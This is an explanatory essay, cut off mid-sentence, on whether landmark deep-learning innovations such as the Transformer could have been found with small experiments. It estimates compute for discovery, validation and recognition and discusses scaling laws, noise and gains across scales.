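# Whether landmark deep-learning innovations could have been found with small-scale experiments

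## What is being asked, and the measures needed to answer it

Deep learning is the kind of artificial intelligence behind today's chatbots, image generators and translation systems. Its large models share several innovations that all existed in some form by the end of 2017: residual connections (shortcuts that carry a layer's input past the layer), the Transformer (the network design that nearly all large language models use), Adam (a rule for adjusting a model during training), normalization layers (which keep the signals inside a network at a steady size) and mixture-of-experts layers (which send each input through only a few of many sub-networks). Researchers first showed most of these on hardware that is small by today's standards. To judge how fast AI can improve when computing power ("compute") is scarce, it helps to know whether even smaller experiments would have revealed them and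 whether the next such innovations will take as little compute to find.

In the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever a version of this question. Sutskever co-wrote the paper on AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the current wave of deep learning in 2012, and at the time of the interview he led a young laboratory called Safe Superintelligence (SSI). He said that AlexNet took two GPUs, the graphics chips that do most AI training, and that the Transformer took between 8 and 64. He estimated that 64 GPUs from 2017 amount to about two of today's. He concluded that research needs some compute, but that proving an idea does not obviously need the most compute anyone has. Patel replied, and Sutskever agreed, that the Transformer did not become famous immediately, and that everybody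 came to build on it because people validated it at higher and higher levels of compute.

Sutskever and Patel agree on the history but draw different lessons from it. Sutskever is talking about showing that an idea works, while Patel is talking about knowing which idea to pursue. Patel asked how SSI, with 50 ideas, would tell the next Transformer from a brittle one. Sutskever answered that SSI's research compute was not so far behind, since its rivals use much of theirs to serve customers and split the rest among many projects, and that a really different approach can be shown to work without maximal scale. He has an obvious stake in that answer. He also gave a counterexample: researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but only enough compute for demonstrations too small to convince anyone. It therefore seems best to measure separately the compute used to discover an innovation, the compute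 used to validate it and the compute the field uses before adopting it.

### Networks, training runs and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers that each transform the output of the previous layer. A training run sets the parameters by feeding examples through the network, measuring the error, adjusting every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeating these steps many thousands of times.

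That error is called loss, and a language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one). In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's internal loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for its newest models. If the figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, a loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct token a probability of about 37% on (geometric) average, and 0.91 means about 40%. Pachocki associates these small differences in loss with the step from fluent conversation to useful chain-of-thought reasoning.

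Loss is a limited measure. The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that it covers only pretraining, the long first phase of training on a large mass of data, and that it varies with the data and with how a developer splits text into tokens. The first limit matters less for the innovations considered here, which mostly change the network or how it trains. The second means that two models' losses are comparable only when they are measured on the same test text, split into tokens in the same way.

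Compute is the other quantity to pin down. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of the kind computers do on decimal numbers, and the total FLOP of a training run measures its compute. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is a speed.) Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, uses a simple counting rule for ordinary networks. Passing one example through the network costs about two operations per connection. Working out the corrections costs about twice as much again, so the total is six. Multiply by the number of examples and by the number of times the run goes through them:

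training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training examples × passes over the data

For language models, the examples are tokens, so training a model with 100 million parameters on one pass through 2 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP. In a mixture-of-experts network, only the connections that an input uses count under the rule, so using the total parameter count would overstate the compute.

### How to tell whether an innovation helps

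Researchers judge a new method against a baseline, the existing method it would replace. The comparison is reliable only if the baseline's hyperparameters are chosen well. These are settings fixed before training starts, such as the learning rate (how large each update to the parameters is) and the batch size (how many examples each update uses). A new method with carefully chosen settings will often beat an old one with careless settings, even if the method itself contributes little to the improvement. In an ablation, researchers start with the finished system, remove or revert one component, train again and measure how much worse the result is.

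A single comparison covers only one training size, so researchers train a series of models and fit a scaling law, a curve that gives loss as a function of compute, parameters or data. The usual form is a power law, in which every tenfold increase in compute cuts the reducible loss, the part that training can still remove, by the same fraction. With an exponent of 0.05, that fraction is about 11%.

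Scaling laws also let us compare innovations by how much compute they save. Suppose the old method needs 3 × 10^19 FLOP to reach a certain loss and the new one needs 1 × 10^19. The compute-equivalent gain is 3, meaning that switching to the new method helps as much as tripling the old method's compute. But if the old method had a bad learning rate and needs only 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP with a good one, the gain falls to 1.5.

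Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, set out the calculation formally. They compare two models trained on the same compute C, one with the improvement and one without, and estimate the compute C′ that the unimproved method would need to match the improved model's performance. The gain is C′/C. They devised the measure for techniques applied after training, such as teaching a model to use a web browser, but the arithmetic works for other improvements too. Two of their cautions also apply to those improvements. The ratio means little unless both models make the best use of their compute. They also calculated each gain only at the size used in the paper that introduced the technique, and left open how the gain changes with training compute.

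That open point is where most of the difficulty lies. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) offers a convenient way to see it, with a model in which capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

capability = k × log F + b

An innovation that raises b lifts the whole line. The old method then needs the same multiple of extra compute at every size, and the gain is scale-invariant. An innovation that raises the slope k makes the lines diverge, and the gain is scale-dependent. If the new slope is k′ and the lines cross at compute F₀, a little algebra gives

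compute-equivalent gain = (F / F₀)^(k′/k − 1)

Suppose, for illustration, that the new method's slope is 10% steeper and the lines cross at 10^15 FLOP. At 10^15 the gain is 1, so an experimenter sees no benefit, and below that the new method is slightly worse than the old. The gain is 2 at 10^18 and 10 at 10^25. Although the gain is larger at 10^25, a careful experimenter with 10^18 FLOP would still have noticed the innovation. Evidence that a gain grows with scale is therefore not evidence that large scale was needed to find it, though it is often read that way.

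### What counts as small

What counts as a "small" experiment has changed greatly since 2012. The training compute figures and chip counts below are Epoch AI's estimates, except for AlexNet's chip count, which comes from Sutskever.

| Training run | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Chips | Compute relative to AlexNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | 4.7 × 10^17 | 2 | 1 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 7.4 × 10^18 | 8 | 16 |
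| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1.9 × 10^21 | not given | 4,000 |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 25,000 | 45 million |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 200,000 | 1.1 billion |

These estimates cover single training runs, not the research behind them, and they get rougher towards the bottom. Construction Physics' *How Much Computing Power is in a Data Center?* gives a slightly different figure for GPT-2, 2.3 × 10^21. For GPT-4, Epoch AI worked from the likely hardware and training time and labels the result low-precision. For GPT-4.5, a later OpenAI model, two of Epoch AI's tables differ by a factor of three. These differences are too small to affect an argument about factors of a million. In July 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known run. It also estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so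 there may well be larger runs whose size nobody has published.

An experiment can be small in compute, parameters, data or number of chips, and these measures rank runs differently more often than one might expect. LLaMA-65B, a 2023 language model from Meta, has 65 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, but its training used more compute (5.5 × 10^23 FLOP against 3.1 × 10^23). By the counting rule above, that implies it trained on nearly five times as much text. The number of chips is also a poor guide to compute, because chips differ in speed and runs differ in length. Epoch AI lists 5,064 chips for AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 game-playing system, and 60 for Xception, a 2016 image network from Google, but Xception used about four times as much compute. A run on a small dataset can also use a lot of compute if it makes many passes over the data, since the rule multiplies examples by passes.

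This is a reason for some caution about Sutskever's GPU counts, which measure how much hardware researchers had at one time but not how long they ran it or how many attempts they made. It also affects what a small experiment can detect. An innovation that helps very deep networks may need many layers but little data to have a visible effect, while one that helps a model learn from a huge body of text may have no visible effect with a small amount of text, however much compute is used.

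### Why the answer matters

Progress is idea-limited if more or better research ideas would speed it up most, and compute-limited if more or larger experiments would. Sutskever leans towards the idea-limited view. He told Patel that the field now has more companies than ideas. Pachocki appears to lean the same way about the near future. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he wrote that simple ideas in deep learning have often gone unnoticed for years, and that AI-driven research could lead to a rush of fundamental pretraining advances "as soon as 2027". But his own evidence is mixed. The same report mentions a footnote in which OpenAI attributes its rapid pretraining progress in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation.

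*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) points out that an innovation whose gain depends on scale may look modest in small runs, so it is hard to identify before someone has used a lot of compute. The paper adds that if most gains depend on scale, limits on compute would also slow algorithmic progress.

The size of the necessary experiments matters most for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems do AI research, the research makes the systems better or more numerous, and software improves ever faster on the same hardware. The compute of one Grok 4 training run is enough for nearly 70 million runs the size of the Transformer's, but only about 24 the size of GPT-4's. With that much compute, automated researchers could try almost any idea they had if Transformer-sized experiments were enough, but they would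 spend most of their time waiting for results if they needed GPT-4-sized ones.

Small experiments could be enough to find the next Transformer even if most of its benefit requires larger training runs, so finding it with little compute would not settle whether an explosion is likely. An essay in Epoch AI's newsletter observes that existing models of the explosion count research effort, and sometimes the compute for experiments, but omit another source of measured software progress, the larger gains that known innovations bring as training runs grow. Fixed hardware eventually removes that source, and in an extreme-case model from *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), better algorithms eventually stop raising capabilities. The essay's author now considers an explosion less likely than before but does not rule it out, since automated researchers might still find innovations that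 bring large gains at the training sizes already available.

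## How much compute an innovation costs to discover, validate and recognise

Discovery compute is used for the experiments that first show an effect. Researchers usually describe at least the successful ones in the paper that introduces the innovation, so outsiders can estimate how much compute those used. Validation compute is used to show that the effect holds up against well-tuned baselines and in larger models. Much of that work happens inside companies, and outsiders see it only as part of a total for research spending. Recognition compute is what the whole field uses before adopting an innovation. Nobody keeps a record of it, and the best available evidence is the size of the models whose results persuaded people.

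### Counting the compute in a paper

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes two methods. One is the rule given earlier, which counts operations. The other starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ training time × number of chips × peak speed × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations per second a chip could do if it never had to wait. Chips often wait for data or for one another, so a run achieves only a fraction of peak speed, called its utilisation. In their guide, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues recommend assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models, though they are uncertain about the best value. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large distributed runs. When a paper reports both the model's details and the hardware, readers can check one method against the other.

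### The Transformer paper

The Transformer paper reports both. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, trained translation models on one machine with eight P100 GPUs. Their base model has 65 million parameters and took 12 hours (100,000 training steps). Their big model has 213 million and took 3.5 days (300,000 steps). They used the hardware method and assumed that each GPU sustained 9.5 × 10^12 operations per second:

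base model: 12 × 3,600 seconds × 8 GPUs × 9.5 × 10^12 ≈ 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP

big model: 84 × 3,600 seconds × 8 GPUs × 9.5 × 10^12 ≈ 2.3 × 10^19 FLOP

Counting operations gives much less. Each training step used about 25,000 tokens in the source language and 25,000 in the target language. One half of the network reads the source and the other half writes the translation, so each parameter handles roughly 25,000 tokens per step:

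base model: 6 × 65 million × 25,000 × 100,000 ≈ 1.0 × 10^18 FLOP

big model: 6 × 213 million × 25,000 × 300,000 ≈ 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP

The assumed speed probably explains most of the gap. A P100's peak is about 10.6 × 10^12 operations per second, so 9.5 × 10^12 would mean 90% utilisation. The operation counts imply 27% utilisation for the base model and 37% for the big one, which is about what one would expect from Sevilla and colleagues. Epoch AI's figure of 7.4 × 10^18 for the Transformer is also much closer to the lower estimate for the big model.

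Besides these two runs, Vaswani and colleagues trained others, for a total of 22. They trained both model sizes for English–German and for English–French, and 18 variants of the base model to test how much choices such as the number of layers mattered. The operation count for all 22 is about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and the runs would take about 17 days on the original machine. With the paper's own assumption about GPU speed, the total would be about 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP. These totals exclude a side experiment on parsing sentences, because the paper does not give its training length.

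An H100, the Nvidia chip in many of today's AI data centres, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second. At 40% utilisation, one H100 would need 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to do the 4 × 10^19 FLOP. This estimate slightly favours the H100, because its peak speed is for 16-bit arithmetic while the P100's is for 32-bit, and because a model this small may not keep the chip 40% busy. Even the higher total of 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP would take only about three days.

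Sutskever gave a figure of 8 to 64 GPUs in his interview with Patel, whereas the paper reports 8. The 64 might refer to unpublished experiments, or Sutskever might have been giving a safe upper limit. The difference matters little here, because 64 P100s have about two-thirds the peak speed of one H100.

Vaswani and colleagues also used more compute than was needed to see the benefit of their design. Their English–German base model scored 27.3 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a machine translation matches human ones. The best earlier system, an ensemble that combined the predictions of several models, scored 26.36. So one run, with about a fortieth of the total compute, was enough to show an advantage, at least for someone who already knew the right settings. That amount of compute was ordinary even by the standards of 2012 to 2014, when most results used 0.001 to 0.1 petaflop/s-days, or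 roughly 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP, according to OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*. On English–French, though, the base model scored 38.1, below several earlier systems, and only the big model beat them. A researcher who had tried only the base model, and only on English–French, might have thought the design needed little compute but wasn't especially good.

The count also leaves out the compute used to train the baselines, because Vaswani and colleagues compared their scores with ones other teams had already published. By the paper's own method, the English–French ensemble of Google's previous translation system took 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP to train, about ten times as much as all the Transformer runs together.

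### Thirty-six innovations

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, made similar estimates for 36 pretraining innovations. He drew the innovations from the technical reports on Meta's Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3 and their predecessors, and included only techniques that the developers had used. For each one, he added up the FLOP of the training runs in the original paper and, where he could, noted the combined peak speed of the hardware (given below in TFLOP/s, or trillions of operations per second).

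| Innovation | Year | Total FLOP | Time on one H100 at 40% utilisation | Hardware (TFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2017 | 1.76 × 10^19 | 12 hours | 329 |
| Transformer | 2017 | 4.0 × 10^19 | 28 hours | 85 |
| ZeRO | 2019 | negligible | – | 50,000 |
| FlashAttention | 2022 | 6.2 × 10^20 | 18 days | 2,540 |
| Multi-token prediction | 2024 | 3.85 × 10^23 | 30 years | not given |

AdamW refines the Adam training rule, and multi-token prediction trains a language model to predict several upcoming tokens at once instead of only the next one. Both change how a model trains, but the multi-token prediction paper used about 22,000 times as much compute as the AdamW paper.

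ZeRO divides the data that training must keep in memory among many chips, so that larger models fit. The calculation is mathematically the same as before, so its developers did not need to train a model to the end to check that it still learned. But they did need many chips at once, with a combined speed equal to about 50 H100s. A laboratory with one GPU could repeat the AdamW experiments, given enough time, but could not test ZeRO properly. Nine of the 36 innovations took negligible FLOP, and most of the nine, like ZeRO, do the same mathematics faster or spread it across more chips.

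For the other 27, Barnett finds that compute per innovation grew by a factor of 2.53 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.86 to 3.38. Hardware speed grew by a factor of 2.14 a year (1.44 to 2.76). Computing speed per dollar improves by a factor of only about 1.3 a year, so researchers must also have been using more expensive hardware. Six and a half years of growth at 2.53 times a year multiplies compute by about 400, which accounts for only part of the difference between AdamW and multi-token prediction. The remaining factor of 55 reflects variation between individual papers.

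The compute behind the largest training runs has grown faster still, about fivefold a year by Epoch AI's estimate. The typical innovation therefore takes more compute each year, but its share of what the leading companies have roughly halves. Barnett extrapolates to 2028 and gets a median of 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. That much compute would be far beyond most university groups, but it is about 1/500 of Epoch AI's estimate for training Grok 4.

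### What a cap on compute would have ruled out

To assess whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by limiting compute, Barnett checked how many of the 36 innovations would have fitted under various caps. A cap equal to GPT-2's training compute would have ruled out only about half, as would a cap equal to the speed of eight H100s. He concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow it in rival states. If anything, he thinks his method exaggerates the effect of caps, since researchers under a cap would find ways to use less compute or run their hardware for longer.

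"About half" is a fair summary of the whole list, but the share changed a lot over time. The table below sorts the 27 innovations with non-negligible FLOP by date, using Barnett's figures and 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP for GPT-2. It includes grouped-query attention, a memory-saving technique from 2023, among the innovations within the cap, although its compute is almost exactly at the cap.

| Date of the innovation | Number with non-negligible FLOP | Number within GPT-2's compute |
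|---|---|---|
| 2015–2020 | 8 | 6 |
| 2021–2022 | 7 | 4 |
| 2023–2024 | 12 | 2 |

Most of the innovations that fit under the cap are either old or among the nine that required almost no compute. Hardly any of the recent innovations that required real training fit under it.

The result for hardware is weaker, because Barnett has a hardware figure for only 23 of the 36 innovations. Of the 13 without one, 12 took more compute than GPT-2 (the other took negligible compute). A cap on hardware would not strictly forbid those 12 experiments, but it could make them very slow. For example, eight H100s at 40% utilisation would need nearly four years to repeat the multi-token prediction runs.

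Barnett finds that the compute used rises with the hardware available. This could be because recent innovations needed more compute or because their discoverers simply had more, and we cannot tell which from his figures. By his count, DeepSeekMoE, a 2024 version of the mixture-of-experts layer, took 1.19 × 10^23 FLOP, but that is the total for every run in the paper, not the compute used in the smallest run that showed the benefit.

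Barnett's compute counts leave out failed runs, preliminary experiments, the earlier work that each innovation built on, and later papers that tested it at larger scale. The counts are therefore lower bounds on the compute actually used. Less compute than he counted could still have been enough, because researchers who had less could have trained smaller models and stopped unpromising runs sooner.

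He also notes that the catalogue covers only pretraining, and only models whose developers published their methods. Developers also tend to cite themselves. For example, DeepSeek invented 5 of the 17 innovations he found in DeepSeek-V3. A more important limit here is that every item in the catalogue is a success that somebody noticed. If researchers tried an idea at small scale, saw no benefit and dropped it, the idea is not on the list, even if it would have worked well in a large model. So the catalogue is decent evidence that many useful innovations took little compute to find, but almost no evidence about how many useful innovations small experiments miss.

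### The runs that papers leave out

Published papers may leave out many of the experiments behind an innovation. "Attention Is All You Need", which introduced the Transformer, credits Niki Parmar with evaluating "countless model variants" but reports 18 of them.

The most detailed evidence comes from a later project, Moshi, a model for spoken conversation that the laboratory Kyutai developed over nine months. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues, 2026) uses the project's internal logs, which cover 3,534 training runs. Final training took less than 4% of the compute, while design and tuning took 71%, debugging and failed runs almost 14%, and ablations and safety analyses 11%. These shares exclude the text model on which Kyutai built Moshi, for which the researchers had only totals.

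A paper normally reports the final models and the ablations. For Moshi, these used about 15% of the compute, so the total was roughly seven times the compute used by the published runs. Total compute also seems to be a larger multiple of the final training run when the work is newer. López-Rauhut and colleagues put it at about 6.5 times the final run for the fairly standard text model, but at about 40 times for the main Moshi model, which was a new kind of system.

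Other estimates are lower. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) puts total development compute at 1.2 to 4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. This is based partly on what developers have published about their models. The smaller versions of GPT-3 add at least 14% to the compute of the main run, and according to the paper the true figure is almost certainly higher because of failures and other experiments. The developers of OPT-175B, a language model from Meta, estimated their total cost at about twice that of the largest run. But GPT-3 and OPT-175B were largely scaled-up versions of known designs. For a paper that introduces something new, Moshi's ratio of 40 seems a better guide, although it comes from only one project.

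The Moshi ratios can be used to roughly estimate the total compute used to discover the Transformer. Seven times the compute of the published runs is about 2.7 × 10^20 FLOP, and 40 times that of the big model's training run is about 3.8 × 10^20 FLOP. One H100 could do that much computation in 8 to 11 days. The true total could easily be several times higher or lower, because the Moshi and Transformer teams worked in different ways and seven years apart. Even a total five times higher would only match one training run of GPT-2.

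The compute needed to find an innovation can depend heavily on how a team searches. *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019) describes an automated search for better Transformer designs that would have taken 274,120 hours on a machine with eight P100s, about 670 times as long as all the Transformer paper's published runs combined. By contrast, most of Moshi's runs used little compute. Nearly 89% of the total went to 13% of the runs, and the other 3,000 or so used the rest.

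Better records would settle some of this. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asks researchers to report their compute use consistently, and some papers now include a checklist that covers whether the whole project took more compute than the reported experiments. The answers can be incomplete even when authors try. In its checklist, *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) estimates about 150 GPU-hours for part of the original work and notes that no timings were kept for individual runs.

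### The cost of validation and recognition

Barnett's catalogue lists discovery and validation separately in one case, fill-in-the-middle training. This method teaches a language model to complete a gap in a text, which is useful for editing code. The experiments in the 2022 paper that introduced it used 6.55 × 10^22 FLOP, and DeepSeek's later validation used 8.64 × 10^22 FLOP, about a third more. Because the original experiments were already large, this case is weak evidence of how much compute it takes to validate an innovation first shown in a small run.

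Repeating runs and tuning baselines can be expensive even without a larger model. *The Cost of Training NLP Models* (2020) estimates that training a model with 110 million parameters costs $2,500 for one run, but $50,000 for 20 runs, ten for each of two configurations. A researcher who can afford to demonstrate an effect may therefore be unable to afford a convincing comparison.

The best evidence from the large companies is that only a small share of their spending on research compute goes into training the models they release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. For two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the figures over roughly the following year were 22.6% and 12.3%. The rest covers experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic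 research and unreleased models. Epoch AI mentions that developers often use the term "derisking runs" for the experimental runs that prepare for a large one, and these runs are a form of validation. Epoch AI also writes in its newsletter that experiments take most of the companies' compute partly because developers need to test whether algorithms scale well.

We can't work out from these shares how much it cost to validate any one innovation, because no company has published how its research budget divides among ideas. They are also shares of spending, and Denain and Wu caution that experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently than final runs, so experiments may account for a smaller share of the FLOP. Still, if OpenAI could have trusted small experiments to predict large ones, it would have had less reason to spend nine times as much on other research compute as on final training. Sutskever's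 view that an idea needs little compute to prove fits the amount of compute used to find the Transformer better than it fits these budgets.

The compute needed for recognition is the hardest to estimate. Suppose that GPT-2, a Transformer trained in 2019, was among the models that convinced people the design was worth scaling up. Its training compute alone is nearly 50 times that of all the published runs in the 2017 paper. Including other Transformers from those years would raise the total, and there is no obvious place to stop. But OpenAI trained GPT-2 to get a better language model, and the evidence about the design was a by-product. Recognition can therefore take a great deal of compute without anyone having to set it aside for research in advance. The delay may matter more, since researchers who wait for results from large models can go on using the older method for years after somebody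 has found the better one.

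## When a small experiment can show a large-scale benefit

Researchers need to wait for results from large models only if smaller runs can't give the same answer. Whether they can depends on how an innovation's gain changes with compute, and on whether the gain at small sizes is large enough to distinguish from experimental error.

### The gain as a function of compute

Suppose that the old and new methods both follow power laws with the same floor E, the loss that no amount of training removes:

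old method: loss = E + a × C^(−α)

new method: loss = E + b × C^(−β)

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* treats the compute-equivalent gain as a function, f(C), defined so that the new method with compute C/f(C) reaches the same loss as the old method with compute C. (Davidson and colleagues started from the new method's compute instead. The two definitions agree when the gain is constant and differ somewhat when it isn't.) Setting the two losses equal removes E and leaves

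b × (C/f)^(−β) = a × C^(−α)

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

The gain is scale-invariant if the exponents are equal, and it grows with compute if β is larger than α. The derivation requires both methods to have the same floor. This assumption is reasonable when both methods train and test on the same text, because the floor reflects how unpredictable the text is, but it is poor for innovations that change the data.

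### Four shapes

The numbers in this table are invented, to show four ways in which a gain might depend on compute.

| Shape | Gain at 10^16 FLOP | Gain at 10^20 FLOP | Gain at 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Growing | 8 | 80 | 250 |
| Crossing from harm to benefit | 0.32 | 3.2 | 10 |
| Absent below a threshold | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The growing gain rises with compute as C^0.25. It depends strongly on scale, but it is already clear at the smallest size, where one H100 could finish a run in about 25 seconds. This growth rate is plausible because the exponents measured for the Transformer and for the recurrent networks it replaced imply about C^0.28.

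The crossing gain grows at the same rate but passes 1 at 10^18 FLOP, below which the new method is worse than the old. Under the formula, every growing gain crosses 1 somewhere. The one in the second row does so at about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP, which an H100 performs in six thousandths of a second, so nobody would notice. It matters whether the crossing lies below or above the sizes at which people experiment. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* raises the possibility of methods that hurt small models and help large ones, but gives no example.

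The formula does not produce the threshold shape. One possible example of that shape is reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, where a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. If the model almost never succeeds, training has almost nothing to strengthen. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (Forethought, 2026) suggests that the method may therefore work very badly below some model size, though it calls the evidence inconclusive. Even if that is right, the experiment could be small, because a researcher can start from a capable model that somebody else has already trained.

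Real gains can vary with scale less regularly than any of these. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending most additional compute on more parameters. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found, in the Chinchilla paper, that parameters and data should grow equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* assumes that the Chinchilla paper's fitted law is correct and derives a formula for the gain from switching to the second recipe. The gain is a factor of about 2.6 at 10^16 FLOP, 1.1 at 10^18, 1.2 at 10^20 and 3.4 at 10^22. Someone who compared the two recipes only at 10^18 FLOP would have seen hardly any difference. Gains can also shrink with scale. Forethought cites a paper which claims that filtering the training data helps at small compute but eventually hurts as compute grows.

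### What stands out from the noise

When both methods use the same compute, a new method with an f-fold compute gain has f^(−β) times the old method's reducible loss. Power laws in language modelling are shallow, so even large compute gains lower loss only modestly. With β = 0.093, the exponent that *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports for a modern Transformer, a 1.1-fold gain lowers reducible loss by about 0.9%, a 2-fold gain by 6% and an 8-fold gain by 18%.

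These must be distinguished from random variation. Two runs of the same method end at slightly different losses if they start from different random seeds, which set the initial parameters and often the order of the data. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, trained their 223-million-parameter baseline five times and got an average loss of 2.182 with a standard deviation of 0.005. If the 0.093 exponent applied there, a gain of 1.1 would lower the loss by about 0.02 at most, or by 0.01 if half of the loss is reducible. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.007, so an experimenter who ran each method once could easily miss such a gain or see one that wasn't there. With five runs of each method, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages falls to about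 0.003, and the gain would usually be detectable. A gain of 8 would lower the loss by 0.19 or more, which would be obvious from one run of each method.

Hardware adds some variation too. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained the same model with the same code and data on two brands of chip, and the losses differed by 0.015, roughly what a gain of 1.1 might produce.

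Repeating runs doesn't fix a badly tuned baseline, because every repeat has the same fault. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives an example with a small LSTM, the main kind of recurrent network before the Transformer. When trained with the dropout settings that earlier work recommended, the LSTM had a loss of 6.5. (Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which helps when data is scarce.) Without dropout the loss was 5.9, with the learning rate tuned in both cases. If we subtract the paper's loss floor of 1.9 and use its LSTM exponent of 0.067, the difference is equivalent to roughly a factor of 8 in compute. So a rival architecture with no advantage could have appeared to have an eightfold compute gain if its inventors had compared it with an LSTM that followed the published advice.

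A method can also remain worse than the baseline after tuning. Narang and colleagues tried 25 configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Tuning lowered its loss from 2.40 to 2.265, or by 27 times the baseline's standard deviation, but the baseline's loss was still lower, at 2.182. Only two of the 25 configurations improved on the original settings.

Forethought argues that larger runs make a scale-dependent innovation easier to discover, because its advantage grows until even careful tuning of the old method can't match it. This seems right, but larger runs may make constant gains harder to detect. If we extend the Transformer curve from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a gain of 1.1 lowers loss by 0.025 at 10^16 FLOP but by only 0.007 at 10^22, because less reducible loss remains. Unless random variation shrinks as quickly, constant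 gains are easier to detect in small runs, which are also easier to repeat.

### Gains that did not survive a change of code

A small experiment can also show a benefit that does not appear in another laboratory's code. Narang and colleagues reimplemented more than 40 published changes to the Transformer in a single codebase at Google. They kept the hyperparameters fixed, apart from a different optimizer for a few variants, and held the number of parameters or operations about equal where they could. Most of the changes did not meaningfully improve results. Most of those that did were minor, made the model bigger or slower, or had originally been developed in the same codebase. The team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check the new implementations, and all six who replied confirmed they were correct.

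Narang and colleagues found that some benefits did not transfer across codebases and tasks. People sometimes cite this as evidence that small-scale results don't scale, but the study used only one model size. Its fixed hyperparameters may also have handicapped some methods. The researchers reply that a useful improvement should not need special settings. That standard is fair for a tool that everyone will use but harsh for a new idea.

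Most proposals failed in their experiment, but two that large models later adopted beat the baseline. SwiGLU, a small change to the Transformer's feed-forward layers that Llama-style models now use, reached a loss of 2.127 against the baseline's 2.182, about 11 standard deviations lower. A mixture-of-experts version reached 2.148. By the counting rule, each of these runs took at most 5.7 × 10^18 FLOP, less than it took to train the original Transformer.

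### Predicting a large run from several small ones

An experiment at a single small scale can measure a gain but can't show whether it grows or shrinks as models get larger, so researchers fit a scaling law to each method's results at several small scales and extrapolate to larger ones.

The crossing gain in the invented table shows how much this can add. With β = 0.093 and equal compute, the new method's reducible loss would be 24% worse than the old method's at 10^14 FLOP, 17% worse at 10^15 and 11% worse at 10^16. Any one of these results alone would be a reason to drop the idea, but the shrinking gap points to a crossing near 10^18 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of the largest run. If a gain appears only above a threshold, runs below the threshold show no such trend. Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review* notes a 2022 finding by Caballero and colleagues that breaks in scaling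 trends are hard to predict from smaller-scale data, although loss usually scales predictably.

The reliability of the curves depends on how well the models were tuned. For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues tried eight learning rates at each of 11 widths (a network's width is the number of units in a layer), using 5% of the normal data per trial. They estimated the best rate at each width by fitting a parabola to the losses, then fitted a power law to how that rate changed with model size. They repeated this for each architecture, so that neither was trained with settings chosen for the other. The resulting exponents have statistical errors of at most 0.001, but the researchers expect larger errors from tuning, the choice of floor and the data.

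Small errors in an exponent cause large errors when a trend is extrapolated to much more compute. In the growing example, if the true growth were C^0.19 or C^0.31 instead of C^0.25, the gain at 10^22 FLOP would be about 110 or 600 instead of 250. A researcher should pursue the idea in either case, but could not predict the size of the gain with much confidence.

In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) tested whether the ranking of architectures at one size holds at others. They trained ten architectures at a range of sizes, more than 100 models in total, on the same text for the same number of steps. The table gives the losses of five. The gated Transformer adds a relative of SwiGLU, and the Evolved Transformer came from an automated search. Lightweight convolutions combine nearby words without attention, while the Performer uses an approximation of attention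 that needs less compute.

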